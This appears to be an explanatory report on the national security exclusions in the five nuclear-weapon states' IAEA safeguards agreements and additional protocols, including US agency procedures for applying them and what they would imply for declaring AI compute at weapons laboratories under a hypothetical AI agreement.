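# National security exclusions in nuclear-weapon states' safeguards agreements, and what they imply for AI compute at weapons laboratories

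## Why nuclear-weapon states accept inspection, and where AI compute comes in

A national security exclusion is a clause in an inspection agreement that lets a state withhold activities, locations or information from declaration and inspection on security grounds. The main examples are in agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities worldwide. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) all have such agreements. They let IAEA inspectors into part of their nuclear industry but exclude their military work. The treaty does not require these states to accept any inspection, and their reasons for accepting it anyway explain much about the form the exclusions take.

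The IAEA uses accounting, monitoring and inspection, together called safeguards, to check that nuclear material stays where a state has said it is. The inspectors' work is mostly bookkeeping. A plant records how much uranium or plutonium arrives, leaves and remains, the state reports the figures to the IAEA, and inspectors compare them with what they find. According to *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a page by the NRC, the US regulator of civil nuclear plants, inspectors also take their own measurements, check the plant against its declared design and use surveillance and unattended monitors. Once a year the IAEA draws a conclusion about the accuracy of the state's declarations and reports it to its Board of Governors, the group of member states that supervises its work.

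### Two classes of state

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state, and Article III requires only these states to accept inspection. They must accept safeguards on all "source or special fissionable material" (roughly, natural uranium and thorium in the first case, plutonium and enriched uranium in the second) in all peaceful nuclear activities they control, wherever these take place. No party, including the nuclear-weapon states, may export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for making it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful use unless safeguards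 will cover the material.

By May 2023, the IAEA had concluded comprehensive safeguards agreements with 182 states (*Safeguards agreements*, IAEA). These agreements cover all of a state's nuclear material.

Leaving the nuclear powers out made sense because safeguards under the treaty exist to catch a state that moves material from a power programme into a bomb. A state that may lawfully make bombs breaks no rule by doing this, so an inspector who found it would have nothing to report. American negotiators made roughly this argument at the time. ACDA (2025), a formerly confidential history of the Johnson years by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, describes a July 1966 speech by Adrian Fisher, the agency's deputy director, in Geneva, where the treaty talks took place. Fisher argued that covering the peaceful activities of nuclear powers would serve no purpose unless those powers also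 stopped producing material for weapons.

Safeguards were not made mandatory for nuclear powers partly because the Soviet Union refused inspectors on its territory, and a treaty without the Soviet Union was not worth having. In 1966 Canada proposed, without success, to make safeguards mandatory for all countries, including nuclear powers. Britain was then unwilling to open even its peaceful activities to international inspection. According to ACDA, the United States had concluded by 1967 that no negotiable treaty could fully answer the charge of discrimination.

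### What Germany and Japan were afraid of

The charge came mostly from rich allies with nuclear industries to protect, and their objections were more commercial than military. *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, from the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, describes widespread worry in 1967 and opposition to the one-sided rule from Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community. The critics feared that inspections would interrupt their commercial plants and show inspectors designs and records that a competitor would pay for, while American and British firms would face neither problem.

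West Germany pressed the espionage point hardest. Its foreign minister, Willy Brandt, raised industrial espionage with the US secretaries of state and defense in February 1967, according to a declassified American paper held by the National Security Archive. The Germans were particularly concerned about inspectors from the Soviet bloc. They also objected that France, as a nuclear-weapon state, would escape the IAEA inspections that its five partners in Euratom, the European Community's nuclear body with its own inspectors, had to accept. India, Sweden, Japan and Italy were the most vocal of the states that wanted the nuclear powers to put their own peaceful facilities under safeguards, according to another American paper at the Archive.

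Washington could easily answer part of this by pointing out that IAEA procedure let a host country reject individual inspectors. A larger answer was already circulating by March 1967, when Fisher sent Secretary of State Dean Rusk a draft memorandum for the President in *Memorandum From the Acting Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*. The draft suggested that some of the allies' fears would ease if the United States let it be known that it was considering an offer to open its own peaceful facilities broadly to the IAEA. The offer would take effect only once safeguards applied to states without weapons. Initial soundings in Congress were favourable.

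### The offers of December 1967

President Lyndon Johnson announced the offer on 2 December 1967, saying that the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards that it was unwilling to accept itself. Once safeguards applied under the treaty, the IAEA could apply them to all American nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance." That phrase later became the legal test for exclusions in the US agreements, and the United States alone decides what meets it.

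*Nuclear Treaty Appeals*, a report carried by The Press (1967) of New Zealand, said that more than 80 reactors were on offer for inspection and cited unnamed sources who said that only six, all in military establishments, would stay closed to inspectors. Counting reactors makes the exclusion look somewhat smaller than it was, since much of what a weapons programme has to hide is in laboratories and in the plants that make and shape nuclear material.

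Britain followed two days later. According to Hansard (1967), the record of debates in Parliament, the minister Frederick Mulley told the Commons that the United Kingdom would offer similar safeguards "subject to exclusions for national security reasons only." One member asked him to name the plants, as the Americans were understood to have done, but Mulley left that to a later stage. He thought France was unlikely to make a similar offer, and he would give no assurance about the Soviet Union or China. All three eventually concluded agreements.

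The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation calls the safeguards offers instrumental in winning over the main industrial states. Decades after the American offer, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the President in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002) that it had been critical to acceptance of the treaty by countries such as Germany and Japan. Both judgements come from the government that made that offer, so readers may want to discount them a little. But West Germany and Japan also stressed the importance of the offers in public, which suggests that the offers mattered to them.

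The offers alone did not settle the safeguards article. The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed over whether Euratom could keep inspecting its own members, which the Soviet Union regarded as allies inspecting allies. That dispute lasted until January 1968, when the Soviet negotiator accepted an American text from the previous November.

### From a pledge to an agreement

The pledge would have been expensive to carry out in full. A committee of nearly 50 governments met from 1970 to 1971 to advise the IAEA's board on safeguards under the new treaty. It realised that the American and British offers together covered about as many facilities as all the states without nuclear weapons had. Inspecting everything on offer would have required the IAEA to double its safeguards budget and spend the extra money in two countries that were allowed to have nuclear weapons anyway.

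To settle the dispute, Australia proposed that the IAEA carry out full inspections only at American and British facilities that were of advanced design or mattered in international competition, and do less at the others. Italy, Japan and West Germany, which had complained the loudest, backed the idea. They were content with inspections at their commercial rivals' plants and did not ask the IAEA to establish what the United States was doing with its plutonium, which suggests that their concern was commercial.

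The United States signed its safeguards agreement in November 1977, and it entered into force in December 1980. According to the preamble, the United States offered to accept inspection to encourage states to join the treaty, by showing those without nuclear weapons that they "would not be placed at a commercial disadvantage." The next clause states that the agreement's purpose therefore necessarily differs from that of agreements with states without nuclear weapons. Another clause limits spending to what that purpose requires.

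The other four states had overlapping motives. *核兵器国の保障措置* ("Safeguards in nuclear-weapon states"), a chapter of a Japan Atomic Energy Agency handbook, compares the preambles of the five states' safeguards agreements. Only the British and American ones mention commercial disadvantage. France wrote that it wanted more countries to accept safeguards, Russia that it wanted to widen support for the treaty and help safeguards develop, and China that it supported the aims of the IAEA's statute and the peaceful use of nuclear energy. The chapter also lists benefits to the IAEA, which can try out new methods in these countries and gain experience at advanced plants that it could not get elsewhere. The IAEA can also sometimes verify a shipment more cheaply where it leaves than where it arrives.

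An agreement of this kind is a voluntary offer agreement, a safeguards agreement that a nuclear-weapon state accepts although the treaty does not require it to. The state puts the facilities it offers on an eligible facilities list. According to the NRC, the US government first reviews each facility to make sure it has no association with activities of direct national security significance. The IAEA can choose only from the state's list, and a facility it chooses, whether for inspection or only for accounting reports, is called a selected facility.

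### Iraq and the additional protocol

For two decades, the safeguards system rested on accounting for material that states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned how far Iraq had got with a secret nuclear weapons programme, even though it was a party to the treaty and had a safeguards agreement. Accounting for declared material does little to reveal an undeclared programme, and IAEA members concluded that the agency needed other means of finding one.

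The IAEA's board approved a model text for additional protocols in 1997, after four years of work by the agency's staff and then negotiation in a committee. An additional protocol is a second agreement, based on that model, that widens what a state declares and where inspectors may go. A state with a protocol in force reports on its uranium mines and ore stocks, its manufacture of enrichment equipment, related research that uses no nuclear material, and its trade in nuclear equipment. The IAEA can compare these reports with information from other sources, including other states.

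The IAEA can also request complementary access, which is a visit under an additional protocol to check a declaration or resolve a question about it. These visits are meant to be occasional, and the model protocol bars the IAEA from checking declarations mechanically or systematically. Because the visits can reach places that hold trade secrets or sensitive designs, the model protocol also provides for managed access, in which inspectors work under agreed limits, such as having some equipment covered. A state without nuclear weapons can use managed access to protect commercial information or knowledge that would help someone else build a bomb. The United States reserved a further right to use it for national security.

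The old argument about fairness quickly returned during negotiations on the new protocol. The United States was the protocol's strongest advocate, and many states without nuclear weapons urged it to accept the same measures voluntarily. Their case was, if anything, stronger than in 1967. The new declarations covered equipment makers and research groups as well as reactors and fuel plants, so there was more commercial information to lose, and the United States again had no duty to comply with the measures it was promoting. It agreed to accept them, subject to a national security exclusion, and signed its protocol in June 1998. By Powell's account, that signature helped persuade many others to sign early, and 61 states had signed by the end of March 2002. All five nuclear-weapon states now have protocols, according to the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington.

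A protocol is meant to let the IAEA detect undeclared nuclear activity, but it cannot serve that purpose in a nuclear-weapon state. The United States, for example, has undeclared nuclear activity and is entitled to it. The State Department's analysis, which went to the Senate with Powell's letter, states this openly and adds that the IAEA "knows and accepts" it. The United States instead promised information and access that would help the IAEA get better at detecting secret programmes in other countries.

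### The same problem with computers

Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence borrow from this system. AI compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. It shares some of the features that make nuclear material countable, since chips are physical objects and large numbers of them need buildings and a lot of electricity. Under an AI declaration regime, states would agree to report their AI compute to each other or to an international body. They might also report large training runs, which engineers measure in FLOP (single arithmetic operations by a computer). No such regime is in force as of October 2026, so any discussion of its rules below applies nuclear practice to a hypothetical agreement.

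Accounting for AI compute is hardest at weapons laboratories, the government sites that design or maintain nuclear weapons, such as Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia in the United States. These laboratories run very large computers, partly for secret weapons work, and hardware that can simulate a warhead may also be able to train an AI model. A full declaration could reveal something about the weapons programme to a rival, but a blanket exclusion would leave a place where a state could train models that nobody else counts. Nuclear-weapon states faced a similar problem with their plutonium. The states that accepted the exclusions of 1967, however, wanted fair commercial terms and did not need to know what happened inside the American weapons complex. Parties to an AI agreement might well need to know a nuclear-weapon state's total computing capacity, and excluding the laboratories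 would leave their machines out of that total.

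## Wording the exclusion in the five states' agreements

The five states' agreements let them keep inspectors away from secret work in one of two ways. The US and British agreements open all nuclear facilities but allow exceptions on a stated ground, while the French, Russian and Chinese agreements open only the facilities the state designates. The practical difference is smaller than the wording suggests, because all five states give the IAEA a list of facilities to choose from. But the wording affects what outsiders can conclude when a facility is missing from the list, and whether the IAEA has any basis for objecting.

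### The American agreement, word by word

The IAEA published the US voluntary offer agreement as information circular INFCIRC/288. In the Federation of American Scientists' online copy, Article 1(a) commits the United States to permit safeguards on all source or special fissionable material in all facilities on its territory, "excluding only those facilities associated with activities with direct national security significance." Article 2(a) gives the IAEA the right to apply these safeguards, in the same terms.

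The words "all" and "only" mean that a facility is covered unless it fits the single exception, which is for national security. Commercial secrecy or inconvenience to the operator would not qualify.

The word "direct" limits which activities the exclusion covers. Almost everything in a nuclear industry has some bearing on national security, if only because a country needs electricity, so without that word the exclusion could have covered almost the whole industry. Shaping plutonium for warheads plainly has direct significance, while supplying power to a city with an arms factory presumably does not. Articles 1 and 2 do not define "direct national security significance", so anything between these cases is a matter of judgement.

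"Associated with", by contrast, widens the exception. A facility with no security significance of its own can be excluded if it is associated with an activity that has such significance, and the clause does not require the association to be direct or close. Suppose a commercial plant makes fuel for power stations on one line and for submarine reactors on another. The submarine work has direct national security significance and the plant is associated with it, so the United States can exclude the whole plant, including the line that serves power stations.

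President Johnson's pledge excepted activities rather than facilities, so on a plain reading it would have excluded only the submarine line. By 1977 the exclusion also covered any facility associated with those activities.

Article 1(a) does not specify who decides whether a facility fits the exception, but Article 1(b) leaves that decision to the United States, which provides the list of facilities outside the exception and may add or remove facilities "as it deems appropriate." Under Article 2(b), the IAEA may select only from the current list. The IAEA's right formally covers every facility outside the exception, but it can use that right only at facilities the United States has listed.

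The IAEA has formal ways to object. Under Article 21, either side can take an unsettled dispute over the agreement's interpretation or application to three arbitrators, whose decision binds both. Article 18 allows the agency's Board of Governors to determine that there has been "any non-compliance." A dispute over an omitted facility could in principle go through either procedure, but the IAEA seems unlikely to win. Arbitrators would have to assess an American security claim, probably without the classified facts behind it, and the United States could point to the words "as it deems appropriate."

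### Locations, information and single instances

The additional protocol needed a wider clause because it covers more than facilities that handle nuclear material. An exclusion written only for nuclear facilities would not have protected a workshop that makes parts for enrichment machines but holds no uranium, or a research plan that the United States had to describe in a declaration.

*A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States* (Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues, 2009) quotes the exclusion in the US protocol. Under Article 1.b, the United States applies the protocol except in "instances where its application would result in access" for the IAEA to activities of direct national security significance, or to "locations or information associated with such activities." The older agreement uses the same test of direct national security significance and also requires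 only a loose association with such activities, but it applies the exclusion to facilities, while the protocol extends it to locations and information.

The word "instances" also changes the unit of exclusion. The older agreement lists or omits whole facilities, but under the protocol the United States can declare a site and leave out one building, or declare a research project and leave out one detail. This makes exclusions more precise but harder to see, and the quoted clause does not require the United States to say that it has left something out.

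In its article-by-article analysis, sent to the Senate with *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* in 2002, the State Department reads the clause broadly. It says the United States can invoke the exclusion to exempt itself from the requirements of every later provision in the protocol. The exclusion therefore removes the duty to declare something as well as the duty to show it to inspectors. The department also says undeclared material and activities will include "certain activities at locations that are part of the U.S. civil nuclear program," so a location's civil status does not guarantee that everything there is declared.

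Article 1.c lets the United States use managed access for the same activities, locations and information instead of keeping inspectors out. The State Department presents exclusion and managed access as two rights that the United States will use fully, and it does not describe any duty to try managed access first.

### Where "sole discretion" comes from

According to the 2002 analysis, the United States has "sole discretion" to determine whether an activity involves information of direct national security significance, and therefore whether and how to invoke the exclusion. The analysis says Article 1.b applies where the United States "decides" that the protocol would give the IAEA access to such activities. President George W. Bush's message to the Senate used the same verb.

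On its face, Article 1.b as Uribe and colleagues quote it sets an objective test of whether applying the protocol would result in access to something with direct national security significance. The clause does not use the word "decides" or say who applies the test. The American reading is that the United States has sole discretion, and the State Department wrote that reading for senators whose approval the protocol needed.

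That reading is still strong. Only the United States knows what its secret activities are, and an outside body could hardly review an exclusion without learning what it was meant to hide. Uribe and colleagues also conclude that the United States may invoke the clause unilaterally and without justifying itself to the IAEA or other states, though they worked at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, so their view is not independent.

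The claim that the IAEA "knows and accepts" that there are undeclared activities also comes from the American side. The IAEA's conduct supports it, since its board approved the protocol, including the exclusion, on 11 June 1998, and the two parties signed it the next day. The approval shows that the IAEA accepted that an exclusion would exist, but it is weaker evidence that the agency gave up any right to question a particular use of it. Article 1.a of the protocol carries over the older agreement's provisions where they are relevant and compatible, and these might include the arbitration clause, but in practice the United States decides when to use the exclusion.

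### Britain's shorter clause

Britain still uses the words that Frederick Mulley gave the Commons in 1967. Under Article 1(a) of the present agreement, it accepts safeguards on all source or special fissionable material in facilities or parts of facilities in the country, "subject to exclusions for national security reasons only" (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland*, 2024).

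Britain signed this agreement in June 2018, as it prepared to leave Euratom. The agreement entered into force on 31 December 2020 and replaced a September 1976 agreement between Britain, Euratom and the IAEA. The old agreement entered into force on 14 August 1978, according to a European legal text in the Lexploria database.

The British clause has no equivalent of "direct," so a remote security reason would seem to be enough. It also doesn't need "associated with," because it depends on the government's reasons for excluding something and sets no test for the facility itself. It is much harder for an outsider to argue about whether ministers had a security reason than about whether a plant has links to weapons work.

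In other respects, Britain accepted stricter terms than the United States did. The phrase "or parts thereof" lets Britain exclude one building and leave the rest of a plant under safeguards, whereas the American clause applies to whole facilities. Britain may delete entries from its list only for national security reasons, while the United States may remove entries from its own list as it sees fit. Article 14 also requires Britain to inform the IAEA if it no longer needs to exclude material and the material becomes available for safeguards.

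The word "only" rules out commercial secrecy as a ground for exclusion, which the allies who complained in the 1960s would have objected to. All five agreements instead protect commercial and industrial secrets by requiring the IAEA to guard them and by letting the state keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises, or in France's case on Euratom's, where the IAEA must go to examine it. A state can therefore put a plant with valuable secrets on its list without handing the design drawings to the IAEA.

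### France, Russia and China offer what they choose

The French agreement closely resembles the British one but differs in the material it covers and in how it labels exclusions. Its preamble refers to the British agreement of 1976, and its first article has the same structure as the present British text, including the reference to facilities "or parts" of facilities and the aim of checking that material stays in civil activities. The British article covers all material, subject to exclusions, while the French one, printed in the IAEA's *Texte de l'Accord conclu le 27 juillet 1978* (1981), covers the material that France has designated. France may remove entries from its list at any time, and the article does not require it to give a reason. Article 14 of the British agreement is headed "Exclusions on Grounds of National Security," while the French Article 14 deals with the same subject under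 a heading that refers to withdrawing material from the agreement's scope and does not mention security.

Euratom may still inspect material that France keeps off its list. The French preamble describes Euratom's work, which includes collecting technical details of civil plants, requiring accounts for nuclear material, carrying out inspections and imposing penalties. Euratom's safeguards also have a military exception. Under its founding treaty, as quoted by Uribe and colleagues, they "may not extend to materials intended to meet defense requirements."

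The Soviet Union was more openly selective. The preamble to its agreement, in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 21 February 1985* (1985), describes the offer as "an act of good will" covering "some of its peaceful nuclear facilities," namely several power stations and research reactors. In Article 1(a), the Soviet Union accepts safeguards on all source or special fissionable material in peaceful facilities "to be designated by the Soviet Union." Unlike the American "all," this one applies only inside facilities the state has already chosen. Russia inherited this agreement.

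China adopted almost the same formula three years later. The first article of the IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989) covers all such material in peaceful facilities that China designates, and the preamble refers to China voluntarily submitting some of its civil installations to safeguards. Like the Soviet Union and the United States, China may change its list as it sees fit. Neither the Chinese nor the French preamble mentions the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which both countries joined only in 1992.

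None of these three agreements has a national security exclusion in its opening articles. An exclusion is unnecessary because each agreement covers only the facilities the state has chosen to include, and no state has included a warhead plant.

A state can still offer many facilities for safeguards under a clause of this kind. *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that China has submitted 30 facilities, including a uranium enrichment plant, a fuel production line and reactors. This is the government's own count. A much shorter list would have satisfied the agreement equally well.

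### What a missing facility means

Britain has promised to cover everything except what it excludes for security reasons. If a known civil plant holds nuclear material of the kind covered but is missing from the British list, there should be a security reason for leaving it out. The American agreement supports a similar but weaker inference, because the United States may remove facilities "as it deems appropriate." A plant's absence from the French, Russian or Chinese list supports no inference about the plant.

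This makes the "all except" form more informative, and slightly riskier for the state that uses it. Anyone who knows which nuclear plants a country has can subtract the listed ones to see roughly which are linked to defence work. This doesn't work for sites whose existence is secret.

The difference also affects what the IAEA could dispute. Britain's agreement, like the American one, lets either side take a dispute to arbitration, and a tribunal could interpret the words "national security reasons only." France also accepts arbitration, before five arbitrators, but a tribunal could do little with a clause that lets France's own designation decide the matter. The Soviet and Chinese agreements send a dispute to arbitrators only if both sides agree. In all of these agreements except the American one, the board can demand a remedy only after finding that the IAEA cannot verify material at facilities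 it has selected, so this power does not cover a plant the state never offered.

For computers at a weapons laboratory, the choice between the two forms would determine whether leaving them out of a declaration implies anything about their use. Under an "only what is offered" clause, a state could omit them without making any claim about them. Under an "all except" clause, omitting them would amount to stating that they do security work, and other parties could at least ask whether that was true of every machine.

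### The five additional protocols

The five additional protocols differ widely despite their shared name. The American protocol contains the IAEA's full model and adds the exclusion and the extra managed access right. Uribe and colleagues compared the five article by article and found that the other four states had left out parts of the model. By then, 86 states without nuclear weapons had accepted the model in full.

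The United States gives the IAEA every category of information in the Model Additional Protocol, subject to its national security exclusion. Britain, France, Russia and China limit their reports largely to activities they carry out for, or together with, states that have no nuclear weapons. The IAEA therefore learns about these countries' foreign partners, which may help it find a secret programme abroad, but it learns little about the four states' purely domestic work.

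All four also drop the item that requires a state to describe the use and contents of each building on a nuclear site, with maps. The reason is presumably that such a description would be among the most revealing information a state could provide about a site with both civil and military work. The United States kept this item and relies on its exclusion to withhold whatever it cannot disclose.

Inspectors can make complementary access visits in the United States, Britain and France. The British and French declarations are narrower, so visits there mainly check dealings with other countries. The three protocols also differ on wide-area environmental sampling, in which inspectors collect samples across a region to look for traces of nuclear work. The American protocol allows it, the British one allows it only where it would help confirm that a state without nuclear weapons has no undeclared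 activity, and the French one omits it. The British protocol described here entered into force in 2004 as a supplement to the old Euratom agreement, so its details may not match Britain's present arrangements.

Russia and China left out Articles 4 to 9 of the model, which contain all the provisions for visits and sampling. Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament website, likewise describes their protocols as having no provision on complementary access. The remaining obligations concern reporting. In a statement of July 1998, Russia said it would apply the model's measures to its nuclear material in other countries, its nuclear exports to states without nuclear weapons, and fuel-cycle cooperation with those states that is relevant to non-proliferation. China's protocol also leaves out the reports on government-backed fuel-cycle research and the article under which the IAEA tells the state its conclusions.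 Uribe and colleagues point out that much of what the two countries report may be redundant, because a trading partner with its own protocol reports the same deal.

Article 1 of Russia's protocol also contains an exclusion, for cases where applying the protocol "would jeopardize the security or the national interest of the Russian Federation." Uribe and colleagues call the American exclusion unique but also note that the Russian clause closely resembles it. The structure is similar, but "national interest" is a much looser test than direct national security significance and could cover commercial or diplomatic embarrassment. The effect of this looseness is limited because the Russian protocol doesn't allow inspectors in, so Russia can use the clause only to withhold information.

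Uribe and colleagues date the Russian protocol's entry into force to February 2000 in their text but to October 2007 in their table. The later date is almost certainly right. The IAEA published the protocol in January 2008, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs claims that China, whose protocol took effect in March 2002, was the first nuclear-weapon state to bring one into force.

| State | Documents and dates of entry into force | Scope of the safeguards agreement | Exclusion wording | Who decides | Access under the protocol |
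|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Agreement (INFCIRC/288), 9 December 1980; protocol, 6 January 2009 | All facilities, minus exclusions | Agreement: facilities "associated with activities with direct national security significance"; protocol: also locations and information | The United States, which claims sole discretion under the protocol | Yes, subject to exclusion or managed access |
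| United Kingdom | Present agreement, 31 December 2020; protocol compared here, 30 April 2004 | All facilities or parts of them, minus exclusions | "for national security reasons only" | The United Kingdom, through its list | Yes, mainly to check dealings with states without nuclear weapons (2004 protocol) |
| France | Agreement (INFCIRC/290), 12 September 1981; protocol, 30 April 2004 | Only material that France designates | None in the opening articles | France, by designation | Yes, mainly to check dealings with states without nuclear weapons; no wide-area sampling |
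| Russia | Soviet agreement (INFCIRC/327), 10 June 1985; protocol, 16 October 2007 | Only peaceful facilities that the state designates | Agreement: none in the opening articles; protocol: "the security or the national interest" | Russia, by designation | None; reports only |
| China | Agreement (INFCIRC/369), 18 September 1989; protocol, 28 March 2002 | Only peaceful facilities that China designates | Agreement: none in the opening articles; protocol: none added | China, by designation | None; reports only |

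The United States has the most elaborate exclusion because it promised the most. Its protocol declarations include several research institutions, especially the national laboratories of the Department of Energy, which runs the weapons laboratories. A state that reports only its foreign dealings can leave such places out, but the United States has to separate civil from secret work inside them, sometimes on the same site, and do so again whenever inspectors want to visit. Uribe and colleagues note that the United States could in theory use the exclusion to confine the protocol to a few isolated and convenient places, or to block complementary access entirely. The text would allow either, so the protocol's reach in practice depends on how sparingly American agencies use the exclusion.

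## Deciding what is excluded in the United States

Congress made the exclusion compulsory for part of the government, so American agencies cannot always use it sparingly. The December 2006 law that puts the additional protocol into effect prohibits the United States from declaring any "current or former" Defense Department or Energy Department site of direct national security significance, or opening such a site to inspection under the protocol (22 U.S.C. 8161). It also prohibits disclosing information of such significance about any site associated with either department's activities. Nothing in the law permits anyone to show the IAEA classified information, including Restricted Data (the Atomic Energy Act's term for secret nuclear weapons information).

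The protocol permits the United States to use the national security exclusion, but the statute requires the two departments that hold most of the country's nuclear weapons secrets to use it. An energy secretary who showed inspectors around a warhead plant would break American law, even though the protocol would allow the visit.

But section 8161 does not define "direct national security significance", so the scope of the ban depends on how the Defense and Energy Departments interpret the phrase. The Defense Department applies it to almost everything it does, while the Energy Department, which is responsible for the weapons laboratories, applies it only to what it could not protect during an inspection.

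### The Defense Department's review

The Defense Department's rules are in Instruction 2060.03, *Application of the National Security Exclusion* (2019), which replaced a 2008 version. It defines an activity of direct national security significance as any current or former department activity "associated with military, national security, or homeland defense capability or intent." Its examples include intelligence, training, supply, research, infrastructure and staffing. Few if any of a defence ministry's activities seem to fall outside this definition, and the word "direct", which limits the exclusion in the treaty text, has no visible effect here. The matching definition of a location covers any place the department owns, leases, funds or uses for such purposes, or once did. The protected information can be unclassified.

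Most of the procedure concerns declarations proposed by other agencies. The Energy Department, the Commerce Department and the NRC collect details, some from companies and private institutions, of activities that the United States may have to declare under the protocol. They send the proposed declarations to the Nuclear Treaty Manager, the Defense Department's single point of contact. The manager checks the essential facts with the agency that supplied them and circulates the proposals to the department's components, including the military services, combatant commands and defence agencies.

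Each component has 60 calendar days to respond. It must approve a proposed declaration that has no link to anything of direct security significance to the department, so in principle it cannot exclude entries out of general caution. If it wants an entry excluded, it must state in its notice that the declaration would give the IAEA access to something the department wants to protect, that the component has too little information to tell, or both.

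The manager then checks the exclusions, asks for missing information if it might resolve a doubt, and merges the answers into one list for the Commerce Department. Copies go to two under secretaries of defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The department reviews proposed changes to the eligible facilities list in much the same way, with the same 60-day limit.

The statute requires the President to send Congress a list of proposed additions and removals at least 60 days before revising the declaration to the IAEA. An accompanying report must give the reasons for each change and certify that every agency with a security interest in a listed site has examined that site and that the government has taken measures to protect its secrets. DoD's instruction describes this as submission for congressional approval, but the reporting sections of the statute require only notice and a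 report.

The two waiting periods together take about four months of each year. The United States must send the IAEA an annual update by 15 May, so Congress must receive the list by mid-March and the components must receive the proposals by mid-January. That schedule leaves no time to merge the components' answers or debate them.

The report to Congress must explain why the government is adding a site to the declaration or removing one. If a component strikes out a proposed entry during the review, the site is neither added nor removed, so the reporting sections do not require anyone to tell Congress that the entry was proposed.

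### Why doubtful cases end in exclusion

The Defense Department declares none of its own activities under the protocol, and the instruction makes no exception for unclassified work. A military laboratory doing harmless research on reactor fuel would therefore not appear in the American declaration. The American exclusion does not apply to US government property abroad, so the department has to protect a base in another country through its agreement with the host.

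A civil site can also be excluded because of its neighbours. The instruction extends the exclusion to any location whose "proximity to or association with" a Defense Department site could give the IAEA access to that site. The definition of proximity mentions relative position, space and time, but sets no distance. Suppose a university tests reactor materials across the road from a Navy research office. If the Navy thinks inspectors visiting the university might observe something at the office, it can have the university's project left out of the declaration, even though the university has no secrets.

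This rule responds to a real concern, since inspectors notice things on their way to a laboratory and some may later work for governments that would like to know about them. But the instruction sets a lower threshold for exclusion than the protocol. The protocol lets the United States exclude instances where applying it "would" result in access to protected activities, while the instruction's policy on neighbouring sites requires only that it "could". Many sites near a military installation could be excluded under the instruction's test but not under the protocol's. Because the United States claims sole discretion over the exclusion, no outside body can enforce the stricter test.

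A component must also exclude a facility if it lacks essential facts about it during the review, and the exclusion lasts until the component has the facts and can decide. Some caution is sensible, because an agency can add an omitted site the next year but cannot undo the disclosure of a site it has declared to the IAEA. But the instruction sets no deadline for getting the facts, so an exclusion caused by missing information could last for years, and nobody outside the government could distinguish it from one that protects a weapons secret.

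Under the instruction, officials must use managed access as much as possible once inspectors are coming. During a visit, the department excludes a neighbouring activity only if the inspection would expose something protected even with managed access in place. This test is stricter and more reasonable than the one for declarations, but by then the earlier review may already have removed sites where managed access would have worked.

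The department's purchasing rules, known as DFARS, bring defence contractors into the process. Under DFARS's *National security exclusion*, when a contractor gives notice that it must report an activity under the protocol, the program manager must either carry out a security assessment to find out whether and how the IAEA could have access, or write a justification for excluding the location and send it to the treaty office of the service or agency concerned. Officials must consider former activities as well as current ones. The rule also allows a contractor's work to be included in the declaration, even though the department itself declares nothing.

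### The Energy Department's test

The Energy Department uses a different test, under which a site has direct national security significance when managed access cannot protect its secrets. The test is in Manual 142.2-1, Kevin Veal's *Manual for Implementation of the Voluntary Offer Safeguards Agreement and Additional Protocol* (2008). The manual gives the details for Order 142.2A, Veal's *Voluntary Offer Safeguards Agreement and Additional Protocol* (2006), which sets the basic requirements for complying with both agreements. Veal wrote both documents for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that oversees the weapons laboratories.

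This makes the result depend on practical arrangements. Whether a building with classified equipment passes the test may depend on whether staff can cover the equipment. The result can also change while the secret work stays the same. If a laboratory builds a second entrance that lets inspectors avoid a classified hall, the department may be able to declare a site that it had to exclude the year before.

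The Energy Department's definition is slightly odd given the protocol's wording. Article 1.c lets the United States use managed access to protect activities of direct national security significance, which implies that a place can have that significance and still admit inspectors. Under the department's definition, no such place exists, because a site that managed access can protect does not have that significance.

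The 2006 statute may explain the choice. If the department had read the phrase broadly, section 8161 would probably have closed every weapons laboratory entirely to the IAEA, including its civil research. By tying the phrase to what managed access can protect, the department could comply with the ban and still declare unclassified work at those laboratories. The manual followed the statute by less than two years, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

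The contrast with the Defense Department is easy to overstate. The Energy Department judges for itself whether managed access would work, and a nervous official, who can nearly always imagine a way for something to leak, would exclude almost as much as the military test does. But that official at least has to consider what inspectors would see and how staff might hide it, while the Defense Department's reviewers can exclude their own department's work without considering either. The national laboratories do appear in the American declaration, so the Energy Department evidently does not exclude everything.

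### Whether the manual is still in force

The manual was in force in early 2026, but its status since August is less certain. The department's page for Veal's manual marks it as current and lists its approval in September 2008, its last change in June 2013 and its certification by the department in December 2014.

A directive of this kind binds the companies and universities that run the laboratories only if their contracts include its requirements for contractors. In a procurement notice, DOE (2008) let the heads of its field offices decide which contracts should include them. DOE's *List of Applicable Directives* (2025) for Los Alamos includes both the order and the manual and shows that they have applied since the contract was awarded. DOE (2026) cancelled no directives when it amended that contract in January. The list for Savannah River National Laboratory in South Carolina, which DOE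 (2026) put into effect on 11 February, also includes both.

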